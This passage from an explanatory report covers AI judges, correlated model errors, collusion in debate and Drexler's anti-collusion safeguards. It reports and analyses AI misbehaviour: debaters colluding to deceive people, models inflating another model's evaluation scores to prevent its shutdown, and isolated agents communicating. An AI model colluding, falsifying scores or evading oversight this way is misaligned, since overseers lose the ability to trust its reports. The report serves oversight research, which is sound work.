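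*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting an 86% increase in the number of notes shown on X, mostly on posts where no human had proposed one. People with different politics must approve a note before others see it, a safeguard that Grok's replies lack. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, so a mistaken note with calm wording and respectable sources might still pass.

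### Guesses that look like answers

A checker that doesn't know whether a claim is true can say so or guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, measures how often AI models guess on questions they fail to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates from 4% to 59% for leading models.

Suppose two checkers can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, so it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 72% of its answers are right. The second answers only 4% of the other 40 wrongly, so it gives one or two wrong answers, and 97% of its answers are right. The second checker leaves more questions unanswered, but its users can rely far more on the answers it gives.

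A low guessing rate is not enough to make a good checker. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 1%, because it declines to answer nearly every question it doesn't get right. The benchmark tests what models can recall, so a checker that can search the web should need to guess less.

Users have trouble telling when an AI is guessing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) finds that people were most likely to switch to an AI's view when its answer was detailed and moderately confident in tone, and a model can write a guess in that style. Looking the answer up may not help, since online research left people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

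### Checkers that can be persuaded

A checker that reads a persuasive message may itself be persuaded. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes how the legal scholar Oisin Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested this with AI models as judges. They took real appeals from Ireland, the United States, and England and Wales in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides of each case. The researchers then gave an AI judge the facts and one set of arguments for each side, choosing at random which model argued which side, and repeated this 24,000 times.

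All 20 of the models and set-ups tested as judges favoured the stronger advocates, which typically won 58% to 71% of their cases. Each advocate would win about half if the choice of advocate made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

This result does not prove that the judges were wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), the longer paper on this research, says legal experts are likely to disagree on the cases, so they have no agreed answers. A strong advocate may also win by finding a better legal argument, which should sway a good judge. No one knows whether human judges would be swayed less. The result still matters for a guardian that has to weigh a skilled persuader's case against a weaker reply, because its verdict may depend heavily on which side had the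 better advocate.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) comes closer to isolating style. It measures how often AI judges change their verdicts when researchers alter features of an answer that should not matter, for example by adding an appeal to authority. Across twelve such tests, the typical 2026 judge changed an average of 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce. The figure for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was 8.7, so newer judges seem no harder to sway in this way.

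The weaknesses of AI checkers differ between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that three models preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o had almost no preference. A persuader that knows which model a guardian uses could pad or trim its messages to match that model's preference.

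## Collusion and shared errors among opposed AI systems

A persuader can exploit differences between AI systems, but those differences also make a second system useful, because a system can't catch a mistake that it also makes. Debate, competing advisers and guardian AIs all need a second system that notices when something is wrong and then objects. Calling one AI the opponent, or buying it from another company, doesn't guarantee that it will do either.

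### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, their answer is right 98.8% of the time (0.81 ÷ 0.82).

If the second adviser copies the first half the time and works independently otherwise, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, and when they agree, they are right only 94% of the time. If the second always copies, that falls to 90%, and the second opinion adds nothing.

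| How often the second adviser copies | Their agreement is right | First adviser's mistakes that the second disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 98.8% | 90% |
| Half the time | 94.0% | 45% |
| Always | 90.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most to someone who relies on a guardian. All three versions of the second adviser are right 90% of the time, so nobody could distinguish them by accuracy alone.

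Two AI systems that learned the same falsehood from the same web pages will behave as if one had copied the other. Researchers measure this with the correlation between the systems' errors. For two equally accurate advisers, this correlation equals the fraction of the time that one copies the other, so copying half the time gives a correlation of 0.5.

A developer can keep one AI from staying silent about the other's errors by instructing it to dispute everything the other says. But if it always objects, its objection to a claim is no evidence that the claim is wrong, so the judge has to rely on its arguments. If both AIs make the same mistake, the one objecting probably won't be able to give the argument that would expose it.

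### Where shared errors come from

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same basic architecture or a similar size. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which was apparently made by extending a related text-only model to handle images, gave the same answer in 97% of the cases that both got wrong. A few companies' models are used in a great many products, so an official could buy an adviser from one firm and a guardian from another that both run on the same model.

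Choosing opposed systems from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests three causes: the companies train on much the same public internet, they use similar human feedback, and their models have similar architectures. It does not establish how much each contributes.

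Those correlations probably overstate how alike the models' reasoning is. A forecasting error depends on the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who give an event a 70% chance for separate reasons will have the same error if it doesn't happen. Some of the models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.

More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants a panel of the most accurate models. This may be partly because good models no longer make easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong are hard for all of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this explanation by adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each question. The correlation between leading models' errors hardly changed on one of their two sets of questions and fell only slightly on the other.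 They could not identify the cause.

### Juries that add almost nothing

Shared errors can remove nearly all the benefit of using a jury instead of a single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small AI models on judging whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges that accurate would have reached about 97% if they had made their mistakes independently, but the top judges got mostly the same cases wrong.

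These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and two members of the best jury came from the same family. A computer program decided which verdicts were right, and its occasional errors would count against every judge at once. So this result alone can't show that larger and more varied juries would fail.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a jury of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The jury was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. A jury whose members had the same individual accuracy but made independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

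A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, it is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this sort could never take the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. (By the same method, ten people were worth four to six.)

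Even a unanimous verdict was weak evidence that the judges were right. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Picking one judge per company didn't help, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

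The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had said, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth fewer than three independent judges. The jury also did better than it first seems, because its average member was right only about 67.5% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answers can't tell which member is best, so voting protects them from picking a bad one.

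The newest models in these studies were no more independent than the older ones. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly higher than if one model had copied another's answer half the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

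Adding five small, freely available models to a jury of six leading ones raised its worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The small models were right only 66% of the time, but they made different mistakes, so adding them raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone did better, at 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about which of two answers was safer, the mixed jury did best. A weaker guardian of a different kind may therefore notice things that a stronger one related to the adviser would miss.

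Letting the systems talk to each other can destroy what independence they have. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise them, the group's accuracy fell below its strongest member's in every set-up. The researchers think judges that had been right adopted confident wrong verdicts from the others. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes AI debaters repeating each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them. It proposes rewarding debaters for filling gaps in each other's arguments, which might reduce honest mistakes but would make collusion easier.

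People can look for shared errors before relying on a panel of AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, about 100 in their experiments, and checking which mistakes the judges share. In 104 of the 319 cases where a majority of their ten small-model judges was wrong, removing one cluster of similar judges made the majority right. This test can only cover questions that somebody can already answer.

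### Collusion as a question of incentives

AI systems that collude could expose each other but don't, whereas systems that share an error don't detect it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines collusion as coordinating on an outcome that suits the systems' own preferences but defeats the purpose of the procedure they are in. Incentives can make collusion more or less attractive, but they can't deter an honest mistake.

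Suppose two AI advisers both slip false claims into their advice, and each notices what the other is doing. In any round, each gains 2 if both keep quiet. An adviser that exposes the other gains 3 in that round, but from then on they expose each other and gain only 1 each per round. An adviser therefore gains more by exposing the other if there is only one round, but can expect to gain more by keeping quiet if there is always more than a 50% chance of another round. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that self-interested agents in repeated games can settle into collusion.

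The people in charge can change these numbers. If exposing a lie earns 11 instead of 3, an AI system does better by staying silent only when the chance of another round is above 90%. Competition authorities do something similar when they let off the first member of a cartel to confess. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies incentives of this kind for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown, including scoring agents against their peers and linking their rewards so that they compete. Shared errors would presumably make peer scoring less reliable, because agents that made the same mistake would confirm each other's reports.

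*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that without debate's zero-sum rewards, debaters would have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. But a developer controls only the debate's score. If training has given the debaters aims beyond the debate, such as avoiding tighter human control, both may gain from a false verdict, whichever of them wins.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

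Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that AI safety researchers have neglected defences built from several AI systems because they assume that very capable ones would inevitably collude. He argues that people can arrange things so that collusion is very unlikely:

- Use many systems, in a set-up where one defector is enough to ruin the plot.
- Make them different from one another, and give them separate and often opposed jobs, such as proposing answers and attacking them.
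- Let information pass between them only through a few chosen channels.
- Have each one answer a single question without remembering earlier ones, so that it can't return favours or take revenge.
- Tell each one only what its own task requires.

Using more AI systems makes a lie more likely to be reported only if the systems don't all decide the same way. Suppose an AI that notices a lie has a 10% chance of reporting it. If 20 such systems decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 12%, and with 50 it is about 0.5%. If they are copies of one model that all reason the same way, the chance that all of them stay silent is 90% however many there are.

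Drexler agrees that people should sometimes treat copies of an AI system as a single source, but he adds that some of the restrictions still work on them. Copies that can't communicate can't agree on a plan that depends on new information. Auditors can also restart a copy from a saved state many times and vary the circumstances to see how it behaves, which makes deception riskier for it.

Drexler presents this as an argument that safe arrangements exist, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute it. That is logically correct, but a developer still has to decide which approach to rely on. One critic thought it a fair objection that copies are reasonably likely to collude and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. The critic also doubted that people could limit communication between models deployed on the internet, or keep a model ignorant of its situation after training it on much of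 what humans have written. Drexler replied that such difficulties affect some of the safeguards in some uses and leave the others intact.

### Why two capable rivals might still cooperate

A deeper objection is that systems with different aims nearly always have something to gain from a deal. Suppose two AI systems want incompatible things, and each values getting its way at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they expose each other, people shut both down and each gets 0. If they deceive people together and then toss a coin to decide which one gets its way, each can expect 0.5, so both would choose to cooperate. To remove this incentive, each would have to count the other's victory as a loss of 1, which would make the coin toss worth 0 as well. Critics doubt that current methods can produce two systems with exactly opposite aims.

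People could offer one AI system a better deal for exposing the other than it would get from colluding. Critics answer that two very capable systems could predict each other well enough to rely on each other to cooperate, while people could not predict either system.

Open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's programs, shows how AI systems might collude even without repeated rounds. For example, a program can be written to cooperate if the other player's program is identical to its own and betray the other player otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can do better by switching to a different program. Real models can't simply read each other's intentions from their code, but two copies of one model, which the original debate proposal uses, come closer to this situation than any other pair.

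Some optimists reply that AI systems with partly good aims would side with people, and that a group of them would be safer than any single system because their flaws are unlikely to overlap. The jury studies give some reason to doubt that the flaws would differ in this way. They measured factual mistakes, not flawed aims, but both come from the same kind of training.

One participant found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AI systems, yet expected two unrestricted debaters to become almost certain to collude as they approached superintelligence. This distinction seems sensible, because a debate has only two members, often copies of each other, and each reads everything the other says. But a debate can be short, the debaters need not remember previous debates, and training can reward them many thousands of times for objecting. So far, that training has produced critics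 that object too much.

A guardian AI fits Drexler's conditions badly. It has to remember its user, needs a lot of information about the user's circumstances, and constantly reads messages from other AI systems. His proposal is much better suited to a laboratory that questions isolated models than to a politician's office.

There is some evidence that AI systems will protect each other without being told to. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes an experiment with seven leading models in which finishing a task would cause another model to be shut down. Some inflated the other model's evaluation scores to keep it running. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the instructions never mentioned protecting it. The models did this much less often, but still sometimes, for a model with which they had only had bad experiences.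 *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, also observed the behaviour in a small model with freely available weights. The experimenters defined the behaviour purely by what the models did and made no claim about feelings or loyalty, but a false score misleads an auditor equally whatever produced it.

Keeping AI systems apart is also difficult. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

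### Whether a rival is in a position to speak

An AI may recognise another AI's lie and say nothing, even if it has no wish to collude. In the story of the politician, the accused adviser leaves many of his tasks to his own AI, which has good evidence of what he has been doing. The email provider's AI may be able to tell that many of the constituents don't exist. But neither AI works for the politician, and anything they sent would pass through the AI that made the accusation, which filters what the politician reads.

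If a warning did arrive, the politician would have little reason to believe it. It would come from an unfamiliar system, perhaps one made by a competitor, and it would contradict an adviser with an excellent record. The adviser could reply that the warning was itself an attack. The politician might then ignore both, or switch to the new system and trust it just as completely.

The other AI may also have no reason to send a warning. Its developer has trained it to do its own user's work and keep that user's affairs private, and reporting what it has seen could break both rules. A company whose product competes with the adviser would have a motive to expose it, unless both companies profit from the same false belief. The theory of opposed advisers also predicts this limit.

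Suppose a rival AI has an 80% chance of noticing the lie, a 50% chance of having some way to reach the politician, a 50% chance of being willing to use it and a 50% chance of being believed. These numbers are invented, but they give only a 10% chance that the lie fails. Making the AI certain to notice the lie would raise this to 12.5%, while guaranteeing it a way to reach the politician would raise it to 20%. Experiments on guardian AIs mostly test whether the guardian can notice and explain a lie. The researchers supply the rest by giving the guardian the whole conversation, a direct way to warn the user and no other job.

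To get this protection, an office would have to give the second AI the original documents instead of the first AI's summaries, and a way to reach the politician directly. Someone would also have to investigate the second AI's warnings and reward only those that turned out to be justified, because an AI rewarded for every accusation would learn to make too many. These investigations would take up human time, which the office probably bought its AI adviser to save.
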